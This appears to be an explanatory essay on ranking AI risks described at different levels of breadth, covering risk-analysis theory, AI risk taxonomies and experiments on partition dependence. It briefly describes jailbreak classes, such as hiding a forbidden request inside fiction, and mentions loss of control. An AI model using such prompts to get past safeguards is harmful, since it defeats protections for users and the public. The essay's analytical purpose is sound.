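# Comparing AI risks that are described at very different levels of granularity

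## What it means for two AI risks to be described at different levels

Companies, governments and research groups keep lists of the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm, and many of them rank the entries. The entries vary widely in scope, and this level of description is usually called granularity. One entry may cover a whole possible future for society, and the next a single trick for getting a chatbot to misbehave. A ranking puts them all on one scale, so their order depends partly on how they are worded.

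Gradual disempowerment is one of the broader risks on such lists. It is the hypothesis that humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labor and thought to run. If AI does that work more cheaply, the systems no longer need people, and people also lose much of their deliberate influence. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. This can happen without any AI system plotting and without a sudden jump in AI ability. General news outlets have covered the hypothesis, including CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), and it has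 drawn criticism, including in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

A jailbreak class is a relatively narrow risk. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". A jailbreak class is a group of similar prompts that do this, such as prompts that hide a forbidden request inside a piece of fiction. A tester can try these prompts on a model and count how often they work, but nobody can test gradual disempowerment this way.

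### Hazard, scenario and risk

The vocabulary for comparing the two is unsettled. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words mean different things in the fields they come from. Those fields also had trouble defining their terms. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that a committee set up by the young Society for Risk Analysis to define "risk" gave up after four years and suggested that each author define the word for himself.

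A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so. Harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, lost money or lost rights. A mechanism is a concrete way in which a risk comes about or shows itself, such as a class of jailbreaks. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write this as "risk = hazard / safeguards". The equation is only symbolic, but it shows that nobody can state the size of a risk without also stating which safeguards are in place.

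Their full definition starts from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer to "what can happen" is a scenario, one specified course of events from a cause to a harm. The risk is the set of all the answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. For a jailbreak class, one triplet might be that a criminal group uses the prompts to write ransomware and shuts down a hospital's computers for a week, with a chance of 1 in 200 over a year, and with so many deaths and so much cost. Gradual disempowerment has triplets too, though an analyst could write out only a few of them and each would run to pages.

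Even the items in such a table are categories. Kaplan and Garrick's own example is "pipe break" in a nuclear reactor, which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. So no level is detailed enough for a label to refer to exactly one course of events. Kaplan and Garrick ask only that the categories not overlap, and they add a final category for everything the analyst has not thought of. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, later pointed out that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. Any list of AI risks is therefore one of many workable ways to divide the possibilities into categories.

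AI policy documents mostly use a shorter definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. That works well enough for one scenario. With many scenarios, it tempts people to multiply probability by severity and keep only the product. Kaplan and Garrick object that the product gives a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance. They prefer a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

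### Breadth, causal position and time scale

"Granularity" runs together three differences that have little to do with one another.

Breadth is the number of distinct scenarios that a label covers. "AI-enabled cyberattack" covers a vast number, including the handful covered by "AI-enabled ransomware attack on a hospital through one class of jailbreak."

A label's causal position depends on whether it names a background condition, a mechanism, an event or a harm. Suppose a list contains weak computer security in hospitals, a jailbreak class, a ransomware attack and the deaths of patients. All four could belong to one scenario, each naming a different point in it, and ranking them against each other would then treat parts of the same scenario as separate risks. Kaplan draws scenarios as trees that run from an initiating event through middle states to end states, so one cause may lead to many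 harms. He adds that branches from different trees can finish at the same end state, which means one harm may also have many causes.

It is not always clear which level an entry belongs to. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes the case of goal misspecification, in which a developer gives a system an objective that only roughly matches what the developer wants. It is unclear whether this is a hazard in any system or only in one that is also superintelligent and scheming. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to place because the name covers a chain of steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the chain into four steps, in which people transfer important decisions to AI, human agency erodes, people lose any realistic way to restore it, and disempowerment becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own argument, since evidence for one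 does not carry over to the rest. Two experts who agree about every step could therefore rate "gradual disempowerment" very differently if one is rating the transfer of decisions and the other is rating the permanent end state.

Time scale is the speed at which the harm unfolds. A ransomware attack takes days or weeks. Gradual loss of control, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it, has no single agent behind it and no single defining event. The UK Government covers 26 long-term risks, including the impacts of AI, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, separately from the emergencies in the National Risk Register. Its reason is that the usual probabilistic impact assessments work less well for systemic and enduring risks.

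A rating also depends on how long the analyst watches for events and how long after an event the analyst counts its consequences. *The role of time in risk and risk analysis* (Logan, Aven and colleagues, 2020) separates these two periods, using the example of Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The count of excess deaths was 534 with an early cut-off and 1,654 with a later one, because infrastructure failures kept killing people for months. An agency that asks what AI might do in the next twelve months, and counts only damage within those months, leaves out nearly all of gradual disempowerment before considering how serious it is.

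How broadly a risk is described doesn't determine how fast it happens. For example, "any sudden market crash that AI trading systems cause" is a broad label for fast events, while "judges in one country stop being able to write a ruling without AI" is a narrow label for a change that could take a generation.

### What the labels alone do to a ranking

Let B be a broad label and N a narrower one whose scenarios all fall under B. B comes true if N does, or if some other part of B does without N. So

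P(B) = P(N) + P(B without N)

and since a probability cannot be negative, P(B) can never be smaller than P(N). This holds whatever anyone believes about AI. A rater who calls the narrow item likelier than the broad one that contains it has made a mistake, and a rater who calls the broad item likelier has so far expressed no opinion about AI at all.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a list of risks. Suppose there is a 9% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack causes a billion dollars of damage within a year, and a 5% chance that AI trading agents cause an accident that does as much damage. Suppose also that the 9% is the sum of three routes that do not overlap: 4% for attacks using an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), 3% for a jailbroken commercial model, and 2% for a stolen model.

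| Rank | One entry for cyberattacks | Three entries for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled cyberattack, 9% | Trading accident, 5% |
| 2 | Trading accident, 5% | Attack with an open-weight model, 4% |
| 3 | | Attack with a jailbroken model, 3% |
| 4 | | Attack with a stolen model, 2% |

The trading accident moves from last place to first, though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind. If the routes could overlap, the broad entry would be less than the sum of its parts, but never less than the largest of them. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) observe in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that defining the categories requires value choices, which can greatly affect the resulting ranking.

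The argument applies to likelihood, and to expected harm as long as no scenario has a benefit that offsets the damage, but not to severity. Suppose the narrow item has a 1% chance and would kill 1,000 people, while the rest of the broad item has a 9% chance and would kill 100. The expected deaths are 10 for the narrow item and 19 for the broad one. But if the broad item happens, the average death toll is 190, compared with 1,000 for the narrow item. In a case like this, a survey question about severity will tend to favor the narrow label, and one about likelihood will favor the broad label.

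Where a risk sits in a causal chain has a similar effect on its probability. A full chain of events can never be more likely than any one of its steps. Once a tester has demonstrated a jailbreak, the probability that it exists is 100%. If there is a 20% chance that criminals then use it, and a 5% chance that such use ends in major damage, the whole chain has a probability of 1%. Someone asked how likely the jailbreak is could correctly give either figure, depending on whether they took the question to be about its existence or the damage. A longer time period also raises the probability. An event with a steady 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance over thirty years, so judging one risk over decades and another over the life of a single model makes the first look more likely by comparison.

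None of this places gradual disempowerment above a jailbreak class. Containment can order two labels only when one contains the other, and most harm from jailbreaks, such as the hospital attack, is not part of gradual disempowerment. The arithmetic does give a reason to discount a broad item's lead in likelihood until somebody has checked how much of that lead comes from the breadth of its label.

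### When "which is the bigger risk?" has an answer

The question of which of two AI risks is more likely has an answer when both are described in terms of the same outcome, period, and assumptions about safeguards. For example, we could ask whether AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals or AI errors in medical diagnosis are more likely to cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2031 with today's safeguards. That is hard to answer, but evidence can help.

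Kaplan and Garrick's curves show why the outcome has to be fixed. If one risk's curve lies above the other's at every level of damage, that risk is bigger. But the curves often cross. For example, AI-assisted fraud may well be more likely than an AI-assisted pandemic to cause a million dollars of damage, but less likely to cause a trillion. Kaplan and Garrick call such risks "not linearly comparable". An analyst can still rank them by assigning a badness to every level of damage and averaging, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information.

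Comparison is harder when the harms differ in kind. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of their hypothesis, relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth and may even grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. That future might not count as a harm if harm is measured in deaths or dollars, and the hospital attack would barely count if it is measured in lost human influence. Comparing the two requires someone to decide how much lost influence is as bad as a death, and more research on AI will not settle that question.

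Assumptions about safeguards are the easiest to overlook. Anthropic gives a hypothetical case about Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak scores zero, in Anthropic's words "because the baseline moved", even though the model behaves identically. For gradual disempowerment, the safeguards include tax policy, labor law and elections, and a rating depends heavily on whether the rater expects governments to use them. A list makes an uneven comparison if it rates gradual disempowerment as if nobody will respond and the jailbreak as if the developer will fix it next week.

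The question of which entry is bigger also has no good answer when one entry helps to cause the other. The UK Government points out that chronic risks make acute ones more likely and more serious. If growing dependence on AI makes a cyberattack deadlier, the same deaths belong to both entries, and comparing the entries' sizes counts those deaths twice.

### Who has to compare, and what they decide

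Kaplan and Garrick hold that a risk is acceptable or unacceptable only as part of an option that also has costs and benefits. So the comparison a person needs depends on the decision they are making.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64. The formula multiplies frequency by the sum of duration and speed of onset, and then by the sum of detectability and predictability. Gradual disempowerment therefore scores higher because its damage is permanent, but lower because its onset is slow. Lowering the score for slow onset makes sense if it gives people time to react. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would, since the pressures to hand work to AI also weaken the institutions that would have to react.

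Regulators decide where to direct public effort and when to intervene. According to Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced formal risk ranking in 1987 to help officials with the first decision. The US government faced the second decision over an AI model in June 2026. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), reports of a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 led the US Commerce Department to bar all foreign nationals from using it, and the company cut off public access altogether. The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute.

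Research funders choose between unsolved problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers system evaluations, the prediction of downstream impacts and the assessment of loss-of-control risk in the same chapter. The size of each risk is only part of a funder's decision, because a grant may be able to reduce a smaller risk but not a larger one.

Insurers decide which losses to cover and what to charge. They settle most of the difficulties of comparing risks in advance, because a typical policy names the kind of loss, runs for a fixed term and pays in money. A ransomware attack fits such a contract, but a slow loss of human influence produces no claim, so premiums would not reflect it however large it was.

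## Sorting the entries of an AI risk list by kind and breadth

People who rank AI risks usually start from a list that others have already sorted using a taxonomy, or sorting scheme. How the taxonomy was built largely determines how broad its entries are and whether they describe causes or harms.

### How the main lists are built

The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into 7 domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains, such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

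The team ran into the problem of granularity early. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in a longer version of the paper that some of the frameworks they collected sorted risks by how, when or why they arise, with categories such as "Diffusion of responsibility". Others listed specific hazards and harms, such as "Noisy Training Data". Neither kind of framework fitted into the other, so the team built two taxonomies and applied both to the entries. One consists of the 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The other, the causal taxonomy, records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

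The domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs under both misinformation and malicious actors. One person coded each entry and chose the single most relevant category. The choice matters because people look risks up by category. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, presents a tool that shows the risks, incidents and governance documents for a subdomain side by side, and a risk filed under one subdomain will be missing from any other that it fits. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorted 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and allowed up to three categories per paper. This keeps more information, but the category totals add up to more than the number of papers.

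The number of entries in the repository mainly reflects how finely people have divided the subject, not how many distinct risks they have found. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first 43 frameworks supplied about 770 risk categories, an average of 18 each. Nine frameworks added in April 2025 supplied about 600, or 67 each, and another nine added in December supplied about 200, or 22 each.

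The same effect distorts comparisons between subdomains. When the database held 1,612 risks, exposure to toxic content accounted for 8% of them and unfair discrimination for 6%. But 63% of the source documents covered unfair discrimination, and only 33% covered toxic content. The documents that covered toxic content had divided it into more separate risks than those covering unfair discrimination. Slattery and colleagues point out that the database doesn't convey the likelihood or impact of any risk, so these percentages don't measure danger.

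*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derives its risk types from rules instead of research papers, based on a line-by-line reading of 8 government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies. It groups 314 detailed risk types into 45 categories, the 45 into 16, and the 16 into 4. For example, OpenAI forbids tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional has reviewed, and Google forbids unlicensed professional practice, including accounting, with its Gemma models. These rules became entries under "advice in heavily regulated industries", which belongs to "Operational Misuses", which belongs to "System & Operational Risks".

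A hierarchy like this shows which entries contain which others, so a reader can at least avoid ranking a category against its own parts. Two entries on the same level can still differ greatly in breadth. The list is also limited by its sources. It was meant to cover risks that companies take legal steps to prohibit, so the sources exclude the frameworks that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. A list built from terms of use can include writing malware, which a company can forbid, but it has no obvious place for gradual disempowerment, which a company can't usefully forbid its users to bring about.

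The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a different method for its 2024 profile for generative AI. Through consensus, a public working group identified only 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include data privacy, environmental impacts, intellectual property and "confabulation", when a model confidently states something false.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has just eight risks in three groups:

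- **Malicious use:** criminal activity using AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- **Malfunctions:** reliability challenges and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

The first two groups depend on what goes wrong, and the third depends on how widely the effects spread. AI propaganda that weakens people's capacity to decide for themselves could therefore go under manipulation or under human autonomy. The report also has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition. It covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Their omission is not a finding that they have become smaller.

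### Causes, mechanisms and harms in one column

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work at the AI auditing company Eticas, argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that most taxonomies treat three kinds of thing as if they were one. A typical list puts "dataset bias", a mechanism, next to "discriminatory outcomes", a harm, and "lack of team diversity", a root cause. They give the MIT repository as an example, though they regard the mixture as a consequence of being comprehensive, not as a flaw.

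Their practical objection is that a flat list doesn't mark which entries are harms, which are mechanisms and which are causes. An auditor needs the harm to know what to measure, the mechanism to know where to look for it and the cause to know what to recommend. Mixing the three also means that one course of events can take up three places in a ranking.

The complaint applies to MIT's categories as well as its entries. Slattery and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy as a classification by effects, and Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that it focuses on consequences. "Environmental harm" is a consequence, but "Competitive dynamics" and "Governance failure" are background conditions that make many different harms more likely, and "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers mechanisms. Experts asked to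 rate the 24 subdomains against one another would therefore be comparing different kinds of things.

Eticas's remedy is to give each risk one entry and to store its mechanisms in a separate field underneath. The entry for unequal outcomes across protected groups has four mechanisms:

- compounded disadvantage for people who belong to several such groups
- designs that exclude people with disabilities
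- worse performance for some groups
- uneven allocation of jobs, credit and other opportunities

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare this to medicine, which separates a disease from its symptoms and treatments. In a ranking, unequal outcomes then take up one place instead of five.

The Eticas taxonomy doesn't always separate causes, mechanisms and harms. It calls "dataset bias" a mechanism and "unrepresentative training data" a cause, although the two are nearly the same. Two of its ten top-level categories, Governance and Organisational Readiness, concern weaknesses in organizations. The paper says that AI systems often discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before deployment, so the top level still lists a root cause alongside the harm it produces. Outsiders can check only part of the rest, because Eticas publishes the mechanisms for a few worked examples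 and keeps the others private, a commercial interest that the paper discloses.

Another difficulty is that one mechanism can contribute to many risks. The same class of jailbreak may help one person extract private data and another write malware. A scheme that lists mechanisms under risks has to include that class under both. This is harmless as long as nobody later counts the copies as separate findings.

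### When to split an entry and when to merge two

After setting the mechanisms aside, whoever compiles the list still has to decide how finely to divide the risks. Eticas has an explicit rule for this, which most taxonomies lack. Its auditors split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together. Under bias, for example, they have separate entries for unequal outcomes (which require statistical analysis), demeaning portrayals (which require someone to read the content), and bias that builds up over time (which requires long-term monitoring). The rule currently produces 70 subcategories, and a typical audit covers 10 to 30 of them.

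This rule works well for planning an audit, since each entry corresponds to a job that somebody can carry out. It also gives people a reason to stop dividing entries. However, the list doesn't always follow the rule strictly. The entry on leaks of sensitive information includes both disclosure, in which a model reveals data that a user typed in, and memorization, in which it reveals data from its training. The two have different test procedures, data and severity thresholds, so under a strict reading of the rule they would be separate entries.

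A more serious problem for ranking is that the rule makes the size of an entry depend on which tests exist. If a laboratory invents one test for three risks that auditors used to test separately, the three entries become one, which can change the ranking even though the AI systems haven't changed.

The rule doesn't help decide how many entries to use for a hazard that has no test, such as gradual disempowerment. There are no test methods to compare, so the rule gives no reason to split the hazard, and nobody tests it together with anything else, so the rule gives no reason to merge it.

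What Galdon Clavell and colleagues do with untested items varies:

- **An empty slot.** Data leaking between the customers of one AI service is a recognized mechanism without a test, so it stays in the record with the space for the test left blank.
- **Holding back.** A category called Autonomy and Agency covers overreliance on AI, loss of skills and loss of meaningful human control. It is the closest thing in the taxonomy to gradual disempowerment, and it stays out of the public version until the company has more experience of applying it. The same goes for 38 of the 70 subcategories, which Eticas classes as "emerging".
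- **A named gap.** The authors say that copyright and patent questions are outside what an audit of a system can measure, and that users need another framework for them.

Leaving an empty slot and naming the gap are both honest ways to treat a hazard that nobody can test yet, because readers can see that something is missing. Leaving a category out of the public list is riskier, because readers who assume the list is complete would find no category for loss of human control and might conclude that experienced auditors had considered that risk and thought it unimportant.

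One way to repair the rule is to replace "test" with "evidence". An analyst would split a hazard if its parts need different evidence, and merge two hazards if the same evidence would always raise or lower the estimated likelihood of both. Gradual disempowerment would then have at least four parts, since Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each of its four steps needs its own support. This version is less precise, because people disagree more about what counts as different evidence than about what counts as a different test. But it also applies to hazards that can't be measured in a laboratory.

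### Linking entries across lists

A person who draws on several lists has to work out which entries overlap. Eticas does this with five match types from SKOS, a web standard for organizing vocabularies. Each type describes how an entry in another list relates to one's own:

- **Exact match:** the two entries mean the same thing and are interchangeable.
- **Close match:** they are similar enough to swap for some purposes. Eticas links unequal outcomes across protected groups to two MIT subdomains in this way, one on unfair discrimination and one on unequal performance.
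- **Broad match:** the other entry is broader. NIST's "harmful bias and homogenization" is a broad match for unequal outcomes, because it also covers other kinds of bias.
- **Narrow match:** the other entry is narrower. An EU AI Act provision on attacks against confidentiality is a narrow match for leaks of personal information, since leaks also happen without an attack.
- **Related match:** the entries are connected but neither contains the other. A jailbreak class and the fraud that it makes possible would be an example.

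A broad risk is at least as likely as any narrower risk inside it, even when the two come from different lists, but a close or related match isn't enough to apply this rule. Exact matches need particular care. If A exactly matches B, and B exactly matches C, software may treat A and C as the same, so one careless match can spread errors through a whole set of lists.

Eticas's own links show how easily entries that differ in breadth or kind can be marked as exact matches. An earlier version of its entry on leaks of personal information lists an exact match with MIT's privacy subdomain. But according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, that subdomain also covers AI systems that correctly infer private facts that nobody leaked, so a broad match would have been more accurate. The same entry lists an exact match with "Prevent PII leakage" (PII is personally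 identifiable information), a control in a certification standard for AI agents. Yet elsewhere in its paper, Eticas declines to equate a risk with a control, because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. Eticas describes its links as tentative and revises them by hand, so anyone who reuses them should check the ones that matter.

It also helps to compare taxonomies in both directions. Someone who only looks for matches to their own categories won't notice a category they lack. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also looked for each of NIST's twelve risks in their own taxonomy. They found that it covered seven directly and four partially, and that intellectual property was missing.

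### Why there is no single agreed list

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) set out to recommend limits on the AI risks that society should refuse to tolerate. They began by compiling existing, overlapping taxonomies to fix the inconsistencies, but eventually abandoned the search for a universal scheme and picked eight categories to work with.

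Their main reason was that the same risk looks different depending on who faces it. In their example, a model makes things up, and its developer may see a threat to the brand. A company that builds on the model may worry that it can't see the training data and so can't make the results reliable. A user may trust the answers too much, while a news organization may fear a loss of public trust in information generally. These harms differ in kind and breadth, and a universal list would have to pick one of them as the official description. Raman and colleagues accept that a standard taxonomy would make assessments easier to compare, but they think it would need to reflect the attitudes to risk of different countries, cultures and organizations, which a review of the literature can't supply.

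Another argument for having several lists is that people use them for different purposes. Researchers benefit from a comprehensive catalog, while auditors need a list short enough to remember. Developers often prefer to sort risks by the stage at which they arise, as IBM's AI Risk Atlas does with categories such as training data and output. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of research in AI ethics and AI safety.

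Their own data also show a drawback of separation. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They argue that the two fields miss chances to make progress on shared problems. Separate vocabularies make such missed chances more likely, and Slattery and colleagues note that even a plain word such as "privacy" refers to different harms in different taxonomies.

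Keeping several lists seems reasonable for research and audits, but ranking risks requires a single working list because the entries compete for the same money or attention. The list needs to suit that decision, even if it suits no other purpose. Raman and colleagues' eight categories are a working list in this sense, but they still mix levels, since "Deception" describes a model's behavior and "Discrimination" describes an effect on people.

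### Tagging eight real entries

Tagging each entry by causal position, breadth and time scale reveals these problems before anyone assigns a rating. Causal position and time scale usually follow from the entry's definition. Breadth is harder to judge because nobody can count all the scenarios a label covers. A rough substitute is to check whether the label specifies who or what acts, by what means, and who or what is harmed. The more of these three it leaves open, the broader it probably is.

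| Entry | Source | Causal position | Blanks left open | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | MIT database | Background condition | 3 | Not fixed |
| Value chain and component integration | NIST | Background condition | 3 | Not fixed |
| Noisy training data | MIT database | Background condition | 2 | Not fixed |
| Malware | AIR 2024 | Mechanism | 1 | Days to weeks |
| Confabulation | NIST | Event | 1 | Not fixed |
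| Cyberattacks | International AI Safety Report | Event | 2 | Days to weeks |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | MIT subdomain | Mechanism and harm | 2 | Years to decades |
| Labour market impacts | International AI Safety Report | Harm | 2 | Years |

None of the three background conditions has a time scale, because their labels don't specify a harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarizes NIST's value chain entry as the use of opaque or third-party components, which may reduce accountability and allow errors. The result could be a wrong invoice or a plane crash. Noisy training data, like a demonstrated jailbreak, certainly exists, so rating its likelihood is pointless. Entries like these belong in the notes under the risks they contribute to, unless someone rewrites them to name a harm, for example "a diagnostic model trained on mislabelled scans misses cancers".

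The entry "noisy training data" also shows that a technical label can be broad. It leaves as much unspecified as "cyberattacks" does, because it doesn't specify what the system will do wrong or who will suffer.

The entries "malware" and "cyberattacks" come from different lists, but malware attacks are a type of cyberattack. A working list should either place malware under cyberattacks or divide cyberattacks into a complete set of types.

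Loss of human agency and autonomy is the hardest to tag. MIT's definition begins with people delegating key decisions to AI and ends with people who feel disempowered or can no longer shape their lives. As with gradual disempowerment, two raters could have different steps in mind, so the entry needs to be split before anyone rates it. The repository's coders had trouble too, and their most common result in this subdomain, for 32% of entries, was "Other" for both who causes the risk and whether anyone intends it.

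"Labour market impacts" has a different defect, since an impact can be good. AI may destroy some jobs and create others, and a rater can't tell from the label whether to count only the losses or subtract the gains. Confabulation is also borderline, because it is an event if the concern is the false statement itself but a mechanism if the concern is a misdiagnosis that results from it.

The count of blanks is a crude measure, because an open blank might have a few possible answers or millions. It can reveal a large difference in breadth, but two entries with the same count aren't necessarily equally broad. The other tags also involve judgement, so a second person should tag the list without seeing the first person's tags. If they disagree about an entry, its wording is probably at fault, and it is easier to fix before twenty experts have rated the entry than after.

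## Choosing groups that can be ranked

Once every entry on a list has tags and clear wording, somebody has to decide which entries to rank separately and which to group together. Splitting a hazard can reorder the list even if raters' estimates for the parts add up to their estimate for the whole. In experiments the estimates often don't add up, because people change their estimate of a whole hazard when it is divided differently. Psychologists call this partition dependence, a partition being any division of possibilities into categories.

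### Experiments on splitting and merging

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested several trees for a car that fails to start, each with four to eight branches, such as "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and divided them among seven branches. Another group did the same with three of the branches missing. Cases that fit the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", but the second group put too few of them there, and college students made the same mistake.

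Showing one branch as two made people think it more important, but adding detail to the tree had only small effects. This is a reason for anyone listing AI risks to put examples in an entry's description and to add extra entries sparingly.

The reason people neglect the missing branches is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree to be complete. Any of these could affect a panel of experts given a list of AI risks, especially if the list comes from a well-known institution.

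Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%. Other people gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Replacing a general description with its parts is called unpacking.

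The theory distinguishes two ways to unpack. Let s(A) be the support that a person finds for a broad description A, and let A₁ and A₂ be its parts. Then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Unpacking a risk by naming its parts in one question can raise the estimate, and asking about each part separately can raise the total further. For example, people may give cyberattacks a higher estimate if the entry mentions ransomware and data theft, and their estimates may add up to even more if each has its own entry.

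Experts' estimates also depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them divided 100% probability between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diseases and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

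The same researchers asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, and survival for longer. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the average estimates should have totaled 100%, but they were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. Organizations that rate AI risks can easily create the same problem by asking the cybersecurity team about cyberattacks, the biology team about pathogens and so on. Each team then compares its own hazard, described in detail, with a vague "everything else".

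One objection is that a doctor who is asked about a disease may reasonably infer that it is a serious candidate. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but they point out that it would inflate answers to any question, including one with only two possible outcomes. They asked some medical students for the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay and others for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% expected. Answers were inflated only when the alternative to the outcome in question consisted of several possibilities that had not been listed.

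Unpacking doesn't always shift estimates in the same direction. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that estimates added up to too little in some cases and too much in others. So cutting every split entry by a fixed percentage won't correct a list.

### Equal shares as a starting point

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest instead that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The starting point would be 25% each for four categories and 10% each for ten. In five studies, they found the bias for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen also argue that forgotten causes,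 ambiguous categories and a wish to please the researcher can't fully explain the results.

In an earlier experiment, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked people to judge the probability of the same event, changing only the wording of the question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and an equal split gives each 50%. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, and an equal split gives each about 14%. People gave higher probabilities in response to the first wording.

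*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) is a preregistered replication of four of the studies. It had 603 American participants, compared with 353 participants in the original samples. The table gives the median answers.

| Event | Equal share, two-way wording | Median answer | Equal share, many-way wording | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 24% | 14% | 15% |
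| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| IBM is the day's best stock of 30 | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction, including the weekday question, where the many-way wording has the higher equal share. But the difference for IBM was too small to distinguish from chance, and the lacrosse result was statistically significant in one of two tests. Ding and Feldman compared eleven effect sizes with the originals and classed one as consistent, seven as smaller and three as showing no effect.

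They also offered people a choice between a guaranteed $10 and $50 if IBM turned out to be the best stock. In the original study, 23% took the bet with the two-way wording and 11% with the many-way wording. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, which is no evidence of an effect. Only the original participants had a chance of being paid according to their choice, so the tests weren't identical.

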